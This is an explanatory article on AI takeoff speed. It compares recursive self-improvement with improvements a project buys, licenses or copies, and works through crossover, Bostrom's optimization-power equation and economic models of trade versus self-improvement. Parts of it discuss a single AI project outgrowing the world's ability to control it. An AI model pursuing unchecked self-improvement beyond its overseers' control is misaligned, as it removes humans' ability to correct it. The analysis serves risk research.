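# How externally acquired improvements affect AI takeoff speed relative to self-improvement

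## Takeoff, self-improvement and improvements from outside

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff speed* means how long that period lasts, or how fast capability grows within it. The speed matters because it determines how much people can do while the change is under way. If a takeoff lasts decades, legislatures can respond and engineers can test each generation of systems before building the next, but a takeoff of a few days leaves no time for either.

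An AI system can improve by working on itself, or because the organisation behind it buys faster chips, licenses software, reads other people's research or copies a competitor. The classic arguments for a very fast takeoff rest on the AI's work on itself, yet AI organisations depend heavily on processors they buy, text other people wrote and methods other laboratories published. Researchers have disagreed about how this dependence would affect a takeoff since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one AI could outgrow everyone else. Writers on the subject often use *project* to mean the organisation that builds an AI system together with the system itself.

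### How fast, and how far ahead

The most familiar scale of takeoff speeds comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Katja Grace summarised the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), an instalment of an online reading group. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The scale is rough, and no class covers takeoffs that last weeks. Bostrom measures takeoff from roughly human-level machine intelligence to what he calls strong superintelligence, a level vastly above the combined intellect of present-day humanity.

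Other writers measure takeoff speed differently. Matthew Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) collects about a dozen definitions, including one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano that is based on the economy rather than on any machine. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even that four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 percent a year, several times any rate the world economy has sustained.

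A *local takeoff* is one in which a single project outgrows the rest of the world, rather than many projects growing together. People often conflate locality with speed, but none of these durations determines whether a takeoff is local. As Barnett's post stresses, Hanson thinks machine intelligence could make the world economy double on a timescale of months, which is extremely fast, but does not expect one project or a handful to pull away from the others. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected a single system to quickly outgrow the world's ability to control it.

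Even when all projects grow at the same rate, a faster rate turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Suppose capability has a usable numerical scale and one project is a month behind another. If both grow tenfold a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2. If both grow tenfold a month, the factor is 10, even though the follower is still improving as fast as the leader. It therefore matters whether an argument about a project's lead refers to time or capability.

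The local and global scenarios also differ in where improvements come from. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes an extreme local scenario with few leading projects, little publication and AI designs so different that an improvement to one doesn't help the others. In the extreme global scenario, nearly all the improvement in any single AI comes from the worldwide economy of AIs or from academics who publish, and very little from the AI's changes to itself. Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario but warned that the features of each scenario need not occur together. For example, secretive projects could still share chip suppliers.

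### Good's argument and the word "self"

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good published the argument that made self-improvement central to thinking about takeoff. He argued that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could design a machine better than itself. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

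Much depends on the size of each improvement, which Good's argument leaves open. If the first redesign raises capability by 10 percent, the next by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. If the gains hold steady or grow while the time per redesign shrinks, capability explodes. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that improvement may fizzle out fairly soon or may become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as capability rises.

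Good's argument also leaves open who does the designing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reads it as a claim about feedback in technological development, which need not involve one program rewriting its own code. AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure can form the loop together, provided that the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. Genewein and colleagues note in a footnote that the "self" in recursive self-improvement is purely structural, and that one could as well write "auto-improvement".

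That looseness is harmless in some discussions and fatal in a discussion of outside help, so the terms need fixing.

- *Self-improvement* is a lasting improvement to an AI system or its successors that the system's own work produced. It is *recursive* when each gain speeds up the next.
- An *outside improvement* is an improvement to a project's AI that others produced and that the project bought, licensed, copied or received as a gift.

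Requiring an improvement to be lasting excludes some of what researchers call "recursive self-improvement". *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, found the term applied to models that revise their own answers, training on data that the model generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that carry out AI research. Revising an answer improves the answer but doesn't change the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes such temporary corrections from changes that persist, and both from changes to the procedure that generates and selects future changes. Only changes to that procedure are plainly recursive. *When AI builds itself* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that "we are not there yet".

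Research by a project's human staff fits neither definition, because it takes place inside the project but is not done by the AI. Until recently, it was easy to distinguish from the AI's own work. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged into its codebase. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the effort of AI agents in its research organisation, as of mid-August, at 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities there and judged the results, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Improvements from such laboratories are therefore partly self-improvement, to varying degrees. Shares of code or hours probably overstate the AI's part, because people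 still mostly choose what to try.

### Seven sources of improvement

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) sorts existing methods by two separate properties, what improves and who drives the improvement. Two other properties of an improvement matter for takeoff. The first is whether the AI's own progress speeds up the production of more such improvements, which would create a feedback loop and so affect takeoff speed. The second is whether other projects can also use the improvement, which affects a project's lead over the others.

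| Source | Who produced it | Does the AI's progress speed up its production? | Can other projects use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system's changes to itself | The AI | Yes, directly | Only if the project sells, publishes or loses them |
| Research by the project's staff | Employees, increasingly with AI agents | Yes, as far as the AI does or speeds up their work | Only if the project sells, publishes or loses it |
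| Purchased chips | Chip designers and factories | Somewhat, where they use AI in design | Yes, any project that can get supplies |
| Licensed software | Other firms | Yes, where those firms use the AI | Yes, any licensee |
| Bought or public data | Writers, users, data firms | No for text that already exists; yes for new data that the AI helps to make | Yes if public; an exclusive deal can prevent it |
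| Published methods | Academics and other projects | Only where those researchers use the AI | Yes, everyone |
| Copied or leaked methods | A rival | Hardly; the rival sets the pace | The rival has them already; others if the leak spreads |

*Paths to singleton* (2016), an older essay, gives a similar list: recursive self-improvement, trade, the seizure of resources by force or hacking, and prestige, which draws the best researchers to the leading project. Its rule of thumb is that much of what is specific to a project is algorithmic, while computing capacity mostly comes from the market. That is still a reasonable starting point, although the essay acknowledges that the line is not always clear. Hiring blurs it, for example, because a researcher who moves from a rival brings both labour and know-how.

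The columns of the table vary independently, so whether an improvement comes from inside or outside predicts little on its own. Chips are the clearest example. According to figures cited by Genewein and colleagues, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades, and for most of that time AI contributed almost nothing to chip design. An outside source can therefore raise capability year after year without any feedback from the AI. There is also a less obvious feedback loop through money, because an AI that earns more lets its project buy more chips of the existing design. This loop speeds up purchases but not the invention of better chips.

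Yudkowsky compares a case where others could use improvements with one where they could not. In both cases, improvements built on earlier improvements. Knowledge crosses national borders, so the country with the most advanced technology does not keep pulling further ahead, and a poorer country can grow faster by importing what richer ones already know. Genes did not cross from early humans to chimpanzees, and the chimpanzees never caught up.

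### Some hard cases

A laboratory may buy chips designed with the help of its own model. Genewein and colleagues count AI-assisted hardware design among the weak recursive loops that already exist, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops alongside software. If the new chip does 1.5 times as much computation per dollar as the old one, and would have done 1.45 times as much without the model, the model contributed a factor of 1.5 divided by 1.45, or a gain of about 3.4 percent. That gain is self-improvement by the definition above, and the rest came from outside. But if the chipmaker sells to everyone, every rival gets the same 3.4 percent, so this self-improvement gives the laboratory no lead.

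When a model is trained on a rival's outputs, the gain is an outside improvement because the rival's system produced the ability. This technique, *distillation*, transfers some of one model's ability to another by using the first model's answers as training data. The case is awkward because projects do much the same thing with their own systems. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, repeatedly trained on games it had played against itself, which is a textbook example of self-improvement. The training step may be almost identical in both cases, so the label depends on whose model produced the data. The feedback also differs, because AlphaZero's better play gave it better games to learn from, whereas an imitator's progress does not improve the model it imitates.

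Thousands of copies of one AI could divide research among themselves. Anthropic described a small version of this from April 2026, in which a group of Claude agents worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and shared their findings with each other. After 800 hours of combined work, they had closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 percent in roughly a week. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. For analyzing takeoff, it is more useful to treat the agents as one system than to count each shared finding as an outside improvement to the agent that receives it, because the findings stay within the project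 and no rival gains from them.

In the last case, a firm rents its AI to the company that writes its tools. Suppose the AI does 40 percent of the toolmaker's work, and a new version does that part twice as fast. The toolmaker then needs 80 percent of the former time (60 plus 20), so it produces tools 1.25 times as fast. The firm licenses these tools and uses them to build the next version of its AI. The improvement comes from outside the firm, but it is still recursive because its rate depends on the AI's own progress. The toolmaker's other customers also speed up, and some of them may be the firm's competitors.

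### Where the self ends

All four cases depend on what one counts as part of the improving system. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, based his account of AI development in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) on this point. He argues that AI research consists of tasks that AI systems can take over, and that the result can be recursive improvement across a distributed system of services, with no single agent improving itself in private. Barnett concludes from this that self-improvement is a continuum, from the entire world working to improve a system to a lone system improving only itself with almost no help.

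How much improvement counts as self-improvement depends on where the boundary of the "self" is drawn. Suppose a project's AI improves by 100 points in a year: 10 from the AI's own work, 30 from staff, 25 from better chips, 15 from software and data that the project bought, and 20 from methods that others published or failed to protect. Self-improvement is 10 percent of the total if the boundary includes only the AI, and 40 percent if it includes the whole project. If the project then bought its chip supplier, the figure would rise to 65 percent, although the same engineers would be doing the same work. For the world economy as a whole, the figure is 100 percent, because no one outside it supplies improvements.

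The AI gains 100 points on each of these accounts, so redrawing the boundary does not by itself change the speed. Ownership can still change how far one project leads its rivals, because a project that owns its chip supplier can refuse to sell to them. This suggests choosing the boundary to fit the question. Estimating how fast the frontier moves requires following the feedback through suppliers, customers and competitors, whereas to predict whether one project will leave the others behind, we have to draw the boundary around that project and examine what enters and leaves it.

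One could object that a definition on which the world has always improved itself is too broad to be useful. The world economy has been improving itself for centuries, and Grace's summary notes that the enormous effort put into making it work better yields only a couple of percent a year. Yudkowsky answers that the brains doing the improving stayed the same throughout. He found it plausible that, with human brains unchanged and no AI, the twenty-first century would see about as much technological change as the twentieth. In his view, AI changes the loop because its product can itself do the research. Drexler also expects AI to automate AI research, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether such a loop would fit inside one project.

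Even a takeoff shared by many projects may leave people out. Yudkowsky observed that human brains could not adopt a newly discovered way of thinking that any AI could, and he compared humanity to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign capital. In such a takeoff, the AIs would trade improvements with one another, and none would be far ahead of the rest. To people outside it, the AI economy as a whole would look much like a single system improving itself.

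## The point at which an AI becomes the main source of its own improvement

An AI may contribute little to its own improvement at first but later become the main source of it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the point where this happens the *crossover*. He expects growth to become explosive around that point, so his case for a fast takeoff depends a good deal on how an AI reaches the crossover and how much others contribute before then.

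### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system smarter. *Recalcitrance* is the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. It rises when the easy improvements run out and falls when one improvement makes the next ones easier. Bostrom's example is a jigsaw puzzle, where the edges go quickly, the middle goes slowly and the last pieces go quickly again. He calls the equation merely qualitative, since its terms have no agreed units. Any numbers put into it illustrate how it behaves and are not forecasts.

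Optimization power comes from the system itself, the project's staff and the rest of the world. Let I stand for the system's part and E for everything else, so that crossover is the point where I = E. Bostrom's examples assume that the system puts all its intelligence into improving itself, so I can stand for its intelligence as well as its effort. E includes the project's staff, so it is broader than outside improvement as the previous section uses the term. In the earlier 100-point example, even if AI agents took over all the staff's work, the AI would supply only 40 points and still be short of crossover.

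However, E is much smaller than the world's total research capacity, because most of the world is working on other things. If the world has ten times the AI's capacity but only a twentieth of that helps this particular AI, then E is half of I and the AI has already passed crossover. Bostrom points out that a single project can have more relevant capability than everyone else combined, as when the Manhattan Project gathered a large fraction of the world's best physicists to build the atomic bomb.

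He divides the takeoff into two phases. In the first, people still supply most of the effort, which probably grows as the project shows promise, because researchers work harder, more of them join, and the project buys more computing power. In the second, after crossover, the system supplies most of the effort, and each gain in its capability adds to the effort available for the next.

### Two projects that start level

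Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* compares a project that supplies all its own inputs with one that the world helps. Both start at a tenth of the world's size and initially grow at the same pace. The self-sufficient project reaches its "singularity", the time at which its growth curve heads to infinity, much sooner and more abruptly. This project is past crossover from the start, whereas the helped project reaches crossover only when it is as large as the world.

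Grace presents this as a graph with a short description. The following equation is a reconstruction, chosen because it is simple and behaves as she describes:

dI/dt = c(I + E)²

The left side is the speed at which I rises, and c measures how efficiently effort becomes improvement. One factor of I + E is the total effort, and the other reflects an assumption that recalcitrance falls as total effort grows. The world's help is fixed at E = 1, and both projects start at I = 0.1.

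For the self-sufficient project, E is 0. With c = 1, its starting speed is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. The helped project starts with a total effort of 1.1, so to start at the same speed it needs a c of 0.01 divided by 1.1 squared, or about 0.0083. Under this equation, I goes to infinity at a time equal to 1 divided by the product of c and the starting effort. That time is 10 for the self-sufficient project and 110 for the helped one.

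The two projects differ even more in abruptness. The self-sufficient project reaches I = 1 at time 9 and diverges one unit of time later. The helped project reaches that level, its crossover, at about time 50 and diverges 60 units later.

Suppose instead that both projects are equally efficient, with c = 1. The self-sufficient project still diverges at time 10, but the helped one starts 121 times as fast and diverges at time 0.91. Outside help now brings the takeoff forward by a factor of 11, whereas before it delayed it by the same factor.

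### Help that replaces and help that adds

The effect of outside help reverses because the two comparisons hold different things fixed. When the starting speeds are equal, outside help replaces some self-improvement. Most of the helped project's speed comes from a contribution that stays at 1 however capable the AI becomes, while all of the other project's speed comes from a contribution that grows with the AI's capability. When the efficiencies are equal, outside help adds to the same amount of self-improvement, so the AI reaches every level of capability sooner.

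Each comparison suits a different question. The comparison at equal speeds applies when someone has measured how fast an AI is improving and then learns that most of the improvement came from other organisations. The AI's own feedback must be weaker than the speed suggested, so a fast takeoff becomes less likely. If a government is deciding whether to let a project buy better chips, the comparison at equal efficiency is the relevant one, because the purchase wouldn't make the project's AI any worse at research. Grace's graph therefore gives no reason to think that cutting a project off from the world would speed it up.

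The result might depend on the squared term, so other equations are worth trying. If recalcitrance is constant, the speed is c(I + E) and growth is exponential rather than divergent. Bostrom's worked example falls between these two cases. Its recalcitrance is inversely proportional to the system's intelligence, so the speed is proportional to I(I + E). If outside effort alone would double the system's capability every 18 months, capability first doubles 7.5 months after crossover and diverges 18 months after crossover.

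The table gives results for all three equations. In each row, the project without help starts at I = 0.1 with a speed of 0.01, and the helped projects have E = 1.

| Speed of improvement | Time until | No outside help | Help, same starting speed | Help, same efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c(I + E)² | I diverges | 10 | 110 | 0.91 |
| cI(I + E) | I diverges | 10 | 26 | 2.4 |
| c(I + E) | I reaches 100 | 69 | 497 | 45 |

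The direction of the effect is the same in every row, but its size varies a lot. With constant recalcitrance and equal efficiency, both projects eventually grow at the same exponential rate, and fixed outside help only puts the helped one about 24 units of time ahead.

Outside help at a constant rate usually changes when an intelligence explosion happens, not whether it happens. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats the case without help by making the speed of improvement proportional to I^α, where I is intelligence. Growth is linear if α is 0, polynomial (like the square or cube of time) if α is between 0 and 1, exponential if α is 1, and divergent if α is above 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that adding a small constant to this kind of equation usually leaves the type of growth unchanged, unless the constant determines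 whether growth is positive at all.

That exception could matter to a young project. Suppose a system improves at a speed of I² but loses 0.05 per unit of time as its skills and software go out of date. Starting at I = 0.1, it gains 0.01 and loses 0.05 per unit of time, so it declines. With a steady outside contribution of 0.06, it grows instead, and its growth diverges.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also proves that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the time per round of improvement shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the self-sufficient project in Grace's comparison needs one unit of time per round, it reaches only 0.61 at time 10, when the continuous equation diverges, but passes 1,600 at time 15. Growth is still far faster than exponential, but the slow development cycle delays it.

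### A gradual change

Grace uses Google to show how weak the feedback can be before crossover. Suppose Google makes searching the internet 10 percent faster. If its employees spend about 0.5 percent of their working time on searches, or a couple of minutes a day, they save 0.05 percent of their working time, and Google makes its next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. Even instant search would raise the factor only to about 1.005, unless people began to search more. Feedback is strong only if a project's product helps with most of the work of improving it. Grace imagines a Google that also drives its employees' cars, coordinates their meals and organizes their thoughts. A 10 percent improvement in all of these might make the employees almost 10 percent more productive.

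In the equation, feedback strengthens gradually as the AI's share of the effort grows, with no jump at crossover. When I = 0.1 and E = 1, a 10 percent rise in the AI's capability raises total effort by 0.9 percent. The same rise adds 5 percent at crossover, when the AI supplies half the effort, and 9 percent when it supplies nine tenths.

A simpler model from later debates about takeoff makes the same point:

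da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the quality of the AI, h is the speed at which people improve it, and r is how efficiently it improves itself. This is the constant-recalcitrance equation with different letters. While h is much larger than ra, a grows almost linearly, and once ra is much larger than h, it grows almost exponentially. Suppose people add 1 point a year and r is 0.1. An AI that starts at zero reaches crossover at 10 points after 6.9 years, whereas people alone would have needed 10 years to get it there. It is then improving by 2 points a year, twice as fast as with people alone, and that speed doubles again after another 6.9 years.

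Paul Christiano argued in those debates that when AI takes over the work of improving AI, it will at first improve at about the same pace as it did under human researchers. If it were much faster than they were, it would have taken over earlier. In the example this holds by construction, because at crossover people and the AI each contribute 1 point a year. Yudkowsky expected progress to become very fast once AI reached a certain level, which in this model would mean a jump in r. If r rose from 0.001 to 1 when the AI reached 20 points, the AI's own contribution would go from 0.02 points a year to 20, and total speed from about 1 to 21. The AI would pass crossover without ever being roughly equal to its human developers. Both views fit the model, and they differ over how r behaves.

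Passing crossover doesn't guarantee acceleration either. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, splits optimization power into a part proportional to the system's intelligence and a constant part from external forces such as a team of researchers. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the speed of improvement approaches a constant and there is no explosion. Benthall describes the speed as rising towards that constant, but with enough outside help it falls towards it. Suppose the speed is (I + 10)/(I + 1), where I is the AI's intelligence and people provide an effort of 10. The AI starts at I = 0, improving at 10 points per unit of time. By crossover, at I = 10, the speed has dropped to 1.8, and it keeps falling towards 1 as the AI does a growing majority of the work.

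### When the rest of the world improves too

The calculations so far hold outside help constant, which is unrealistic during a takeoff. Grace, in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), observes that before crossover most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, and says this suggests the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If so, a project could improve rapidly without gaining much of a lead.

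The inference works well for better chips and published methods, which the world also produces for its own use. It is weaker when the help goes only to one project, as the work of the project's staff does. Bostrom's definition counts that work as coming from outside the system too. The inference fails when the AI draws on things that already exist, such as the books in a library, because no one has to produce anything new for the AI to learn from them.

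Growth in the outside world also delays crossover. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argues that even the quickest growth need not lead to crossover, because a huge project might still rely mostly on trade with a society that is growing too, partly through other AI projects. In the equation with constant recalcitrance, let c be 0.1 per year, with I = 0.1 and E = 1 at the start. If outside effort stays constant, the AI reaches crossover after 6.0 years. If outside effort grows continuously at 5 percent a year, crossover takes 7.1 years, although the AI is more capable at every date after the start.

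If outside effort grows at 25 percent a year, the AI never reaches crossover, because its own effort levels off at two thirds of the outside effort. Its capability still grows at 25 percent a year in the long run, compared with 10 percent if outside help stayed constant. In this model, outside effort prevents crossover whenever it grows at least twice as fast as the AI could grow alone. So even if Hanson is right that no single project could out-innovate the whole world, his objection counts against one project pulling ahead, not against a fast takeoff.

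According to another comment on the same post, an AI could become strongly superintelligent and still get most of its improvement from others. Bostrom measures strong superintelligence against humanity as it was in 2014, so that milestone stays fixed while his crossover milestone moves up as civilization improves.

When crossover happens, it can turn a modest lead into a large one. Bostrom describes two projects, one six months ahead of the other. Each takes nine months to get from human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches crossover, even though their takeoffs overlap. The example assumes that the leader's progress doesn't affect the follower's schedule. If the follower could use the leader's improvements, it would reach superintelligence sooner.

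### Bostrom's argument in ten steps

Grace also reconstructs Bostrom's whole argument for a relatively fast takeoff, which she does not think succeeds. In slightly shortened form, it runs:

1. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance.
2. Recalcitrance will probably fall or hold steady when AI reaches human level.
3. Optimization power will increase after AI reaches human level.
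4. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance will stay high for a while before crossover.
5. A high ratio before crossover will produce explosive growth, or else crossover is close.
6. Therefore human-level AI will reach crossover within minutes to years.
7. After crossover, optimization power will climb ever faster, in line with the AI's own capacity.
8. Recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.
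9. Therefore AI will get from crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.
10. Therefore human-level AI will probably become superintelligent within minutes to years.

Grace notes that the argument seems to assume some of these steps without the chapter stating them. She cites a page of the book for every premise except steps 4, 5 and 8. Outside effort matters most in steps 3 to 5 and in step 7.

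Step 3 is plausible, since success attracts money and people, although Bostrom notes that some of the new effort may go to competing projects. How much the money speeds up progress is less clear. Grace looked at renewable energy, which she chose before knowing the results. Government funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, but she found surprisingly little relationship between funding and the technologies' performance, and some of the performance curves were almost straight lines. A commenter replied with DNA sequencing, where costs fell sharply after the Human Genome Project brought in money. The commenter thought funding helped there because several technical approaches were already available, whereas renewable energy had no such easy gains. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they show that a surge of funding doesn't reliably speed up progress.

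Grace considers step 5 the most controversial. According to a comment on her post, the difficulty is that an increase in effort is far from enough to show that a project will come to rival the world in producing its own inputs. Effort on all sorts of projects increases all the time without that happening.

The equations partly support the objection. With constant recalcitrance and c = 0.1 per year, an AI at 0.1 reaches crossover in 6.0 years if outside effort is 1, and in 6.9 years if outside effort is 100. The extra help makes the AI improve much faster, but it also raises the level the AI has to match. If recalcitrance falls as total effort grows, as in the squared equation, more help brings crossover closer, and ten times as much help cuts the time to about an eighth. Step 2 allows recalcitrance to stay constant, but more outside effort brings crossover closer only if recalcitrance falls.

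Outside effort matters more in the other branch of step 5, explosive growth before crossover. In the example with an outside effort of 100, the AI has only just reached crossover after 6.9 years, when it is a thousand times as capable as at the start. That much help would produce a takeoff of moderate speed on Bostrom's scale almost regardless of the AI's own efforts. But the outside effort would have to be a thousand times the AI's own starting effort, and step 3 implies only an increase. Step 4 also requires the ratio to stay high, so a brief burst of investment would not be enough.

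Step 7 is almost a matter of arithmetic, because a more capable AI can put more effort into its next improvement, both before and after crossover. But it assumes that the AI uses its growing capacity to improve itself. An AI that could earn more by working for others might do so much of the time, and its project could use the income to buy improvements.

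## How an AI project would divide its effort between trade and self-improvement

Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* treats an AI's choice between improving itself and earning money to buy improvements as an economics problem. He argues that even fast self-improvement isolates a project from the wider economy only if it is the fastest way to improve. If the AI could improve faster by trading, it would trade, and its progress would depend on progress elsewhere.

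### The best split

In the model, an AI's intelligence I depends on its hardware H and its software S. Hardware is for sale at a price p, measured in units of the AI's effort. Nobody sells suitable software, so the AI has to write its own. It puts a share x of its effort into software and the rest into paid work, and it spends everything it earns on hardware. In a simple version:

I = √(HS)

dS/dt = xI

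dH/dt = (1 − x)I/p

The square root gives each input diminishing returns. Doubling both inputs doubles intelligence, but doubling only one raises it by 41 percent.

We can find the best x by adding up the effort that went into the two inputs, pH + S. Each unit of effort raises this total by one, whether the AI spends it on programming or on earning, so the total grows at rate I. The AI therefore does best by always getting as much intelligence as possible from the current total. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so the AI should keep pH equal to S. While the price stays constant, it does this by spending exactly half its effort on each activity, however expensive hardware is.

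Suppose the AI starts with H = S = 1 and the price is 1. If it only improves itself, software reaches 9 after 4 units of time and intelligence reaches 3. If it only buys hardware, intelligence also reaches 3. If it splits its effort evenly, both inputs grow exponentially and intelligence reaches about 7.4. By time 10, the even split gives an intelligence of about 148, while either pure strategy gives 6.

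The two inputs need not matter equally. If I = H^a·S^b, the same reasoning gives x = b/(a + b), so an AI for which software matters three times as much as hardware puts three quarters of its effort into software. With this split the two inputs grow in proportion, so growth is polynomial if a + b is below 1, exponential if it equals 1, and divergent if it is above 1. Hoffman points out that the formula for I is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists commonly use to combine inputs such as labour and capital.

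The rule for x holds for any measure of intelligence that rises with H^a·S^b, but the growth pattern depends on which measure is used. In Hoffman's first example, intelligence equals the logarithm of HS. The even split is still best, but intelligence grows only about as fast as the logarithm of time.

### How closely the AI depends on the market

In the simple version, an AI that splits its effort evenly grows at a rate of 1/(2√p), so quadrupling the price of hardware halves its growth rate. Hardware makers therefore affect takeoff speed even though the AI does half the work itself. If the price suddenly quadrupled, the AI would stop buying hardware and work only on its software until pH and S were equal again. That would take 2 units of time, during which its intelligence would double, compared with growing 2.7-fold at the old price.

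When a + b = 1, growth is proportional to 1/p^a, so quadrupling the price p cuts growth by 13 percent if a is 0.1 and by 71 percent if a is 0.9.

If an AI loses all access to the market, H stays fixed and the speed of self-improvement is proportional to S^b, so the outcome depends on b. In the simple version, b is 0.5 and the isolated AI's intelligence grows only linearly. But if b is 1.5 and a is 0.5, the intelligence of an AI starting from H = S = 1 diverges at time 2 without trade and at about 1.6 with it. A government that stopped this AI from buying chips would therefore delay it by only about 0.4 units of time.

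Relying on the market doesn't by itself narrow the gap between projects. Two projects that pay the same price and have the same a and b grow at the same rate if a + b = 1, so a leader with twice its rival's intelligence stays twice as intelligent. If a + b is above 1, the leader pulls away, even though both buy from the same suppliers. Hoffman thinks a single winner is unlikely if projects share or license their algorithms, because anyone could then assemble a leading AI whenever it was profitable. If projects keep their algorithms secret and put most of their effort into improving them, the situation starts to resemble the classic picture of recursive self-improvement.

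As the supply of hardware grows, a late starter can still follow the same path with a smaller share of its computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory whose computing power doubles every six months regardless of what it does. At full speed, the laboratory devotes half of that power to making its AI more capable. A laboratory that starts a year late has four times as much computing power at each stage, so it can do the same research with an eighth of it. It stays a year behind but has far more computing power left for customers.

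### Comparative advantage

Hoffman's AI trades because it cannot make hardware. A more capable AI might be able to design and build chips better than any chipmaker and still buy them, because the choice depends on comparative advantage, or how much of one thing a producer gives up to make another.

Suppose a day of the AI's effort produces 10 units of software or 2 of hardware, and a day of the chipmaker's produces 1 unit of either. The AI is better at both, but it gives up 5 units of software for each unit of hardware it makes, whereas the chipmaker gives up only 1. If they trade 2 units of software for each unit of hardware, the AI can spend a day programming and exchange the result for 5 units of hardware instead of making 2. The chipmaker gains too, because it receives 2 units of software for each unit of hardware, when it could have made only 1 in the same time.

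This guarantees a gain from trade, but the gain may be tiny. If the AI needs 1,000 units of hardware a day and the chipmaker can supply only one, the AI must devote 500 days' worth of effort, spread over many copies of itself, to making the rest. Buying the single unit saves 0.3 of a day, or 0.06 percent. An AI could therefore trade according to comparative advantage and still be almost self-sufficient, because it needs far more hardware than its suppliers can provide.

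Comparative advantage also affects which work an AI does for pay. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models an economy with many kinds of jobs, where people's advantage over computers varies by job. While computers are expensive, they do only the few jobs where they compare best with people, and they take over others as they get cheaper. An AI that programs very well but manages factories badly would sell programming and buy chips. But improving its own software is also programming, so the skill that makes self-improvement productive also raises the pay the AI gives up by working on itself.

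### Changing prices, profits and loans

Hoffman extends the model to a growing economy. An AI's work may become more valuable as the world gets richer, since a new drug is worth more when more people can afford it. Hardware may also become cheaper. Either change lets an hour of paid work buy more hardware, so both enter the equations in the same way. Hoffman concludes that the best x is still b/(a + b).

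That is only approximately true. In the simple version, when the price is 1 and falling by 10 percent per unit of time, the AI has to make up for the falling price to keep the value of its hardware equal to S, which leaves 45 percent of its effort for software. But as Hanson notes, falling prices also make buyers prefer to wait. An AI that plans ahead therefore holds less hardware, which nearly cancels the first adjustment and brings software's share back to about 49.5 percent. Both adjustments become negligible once the AI grows much faster than prices change.

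The AI's growth can accelerate even when the split between trade and self-improvement is stable. If computing power per dollar kept growing 1.5-fold a year, the AI's growth rate would rise by about 22 percent a year once the AI was growing much faster than computing prices were falling. Growth would be faster than exponential even with a + b = 1, and the acceleration would come from chipmakers' progress rather than from the AI.

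Competition could remove this effect. In Hanson's model, once machines can do any human job, investors keep building them until wages fall in step with computer prices. An hour's wages then buy the same amount of hardware however cheap computers become. If computer prices halve every two years and investors require a 5 percent return, a machine earns about 40 percent of its purchase price a year. An AI that did better work than the machines anyone could buy would earn more, so its earnings would depend on its lead over its competitors.

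A project may also pay some of its income to investors, or an independent AI might invest in other assets that yield more. The rule for x then applies to whatever effort the project reinvests. If it pays out a fifth, the simple model's growth rate drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and intelligence at time 4 is 5.0 instead of 7.4.

Borrowing, by contrast, lets a project shift its AI from paid work to programming, up to a limit, because money buys hardware but not software. If the AI would otherwise split its effort evenly between the two, loans worth as much as its total effort pay for all the hardware. The AI can then work only on its software, and growth doubles before interest. Further loans can only add hardware. Increasing the loans to three times the AI's effort would raise the growth rate from 1 to 1.7, compared with 2 if money could also buy software. In general, the limit comes when borrowed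 money makes up a share a/(a + b) of total resources, where a is hardware's exponent and b is software's. Hoffman's post puts software's exponent in the numerator, but it should be hardware's.

### How laboratories divide their computing power

AI companies face a similar choice, since the same chips can serve paying customers or run research. The comparison with Hoffman's model is loose because people still make the decision and do much of the research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks spending on AI, has published accounts for Anthropic and the Chinese firms MiniMax and Z.ai. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain. The table shows what share of each company's combined computing costs for research and customers went to research.

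| Company and period | Revenue as a share of expenses | Research's share of computing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 46% | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | 17% | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 9% | 95% |

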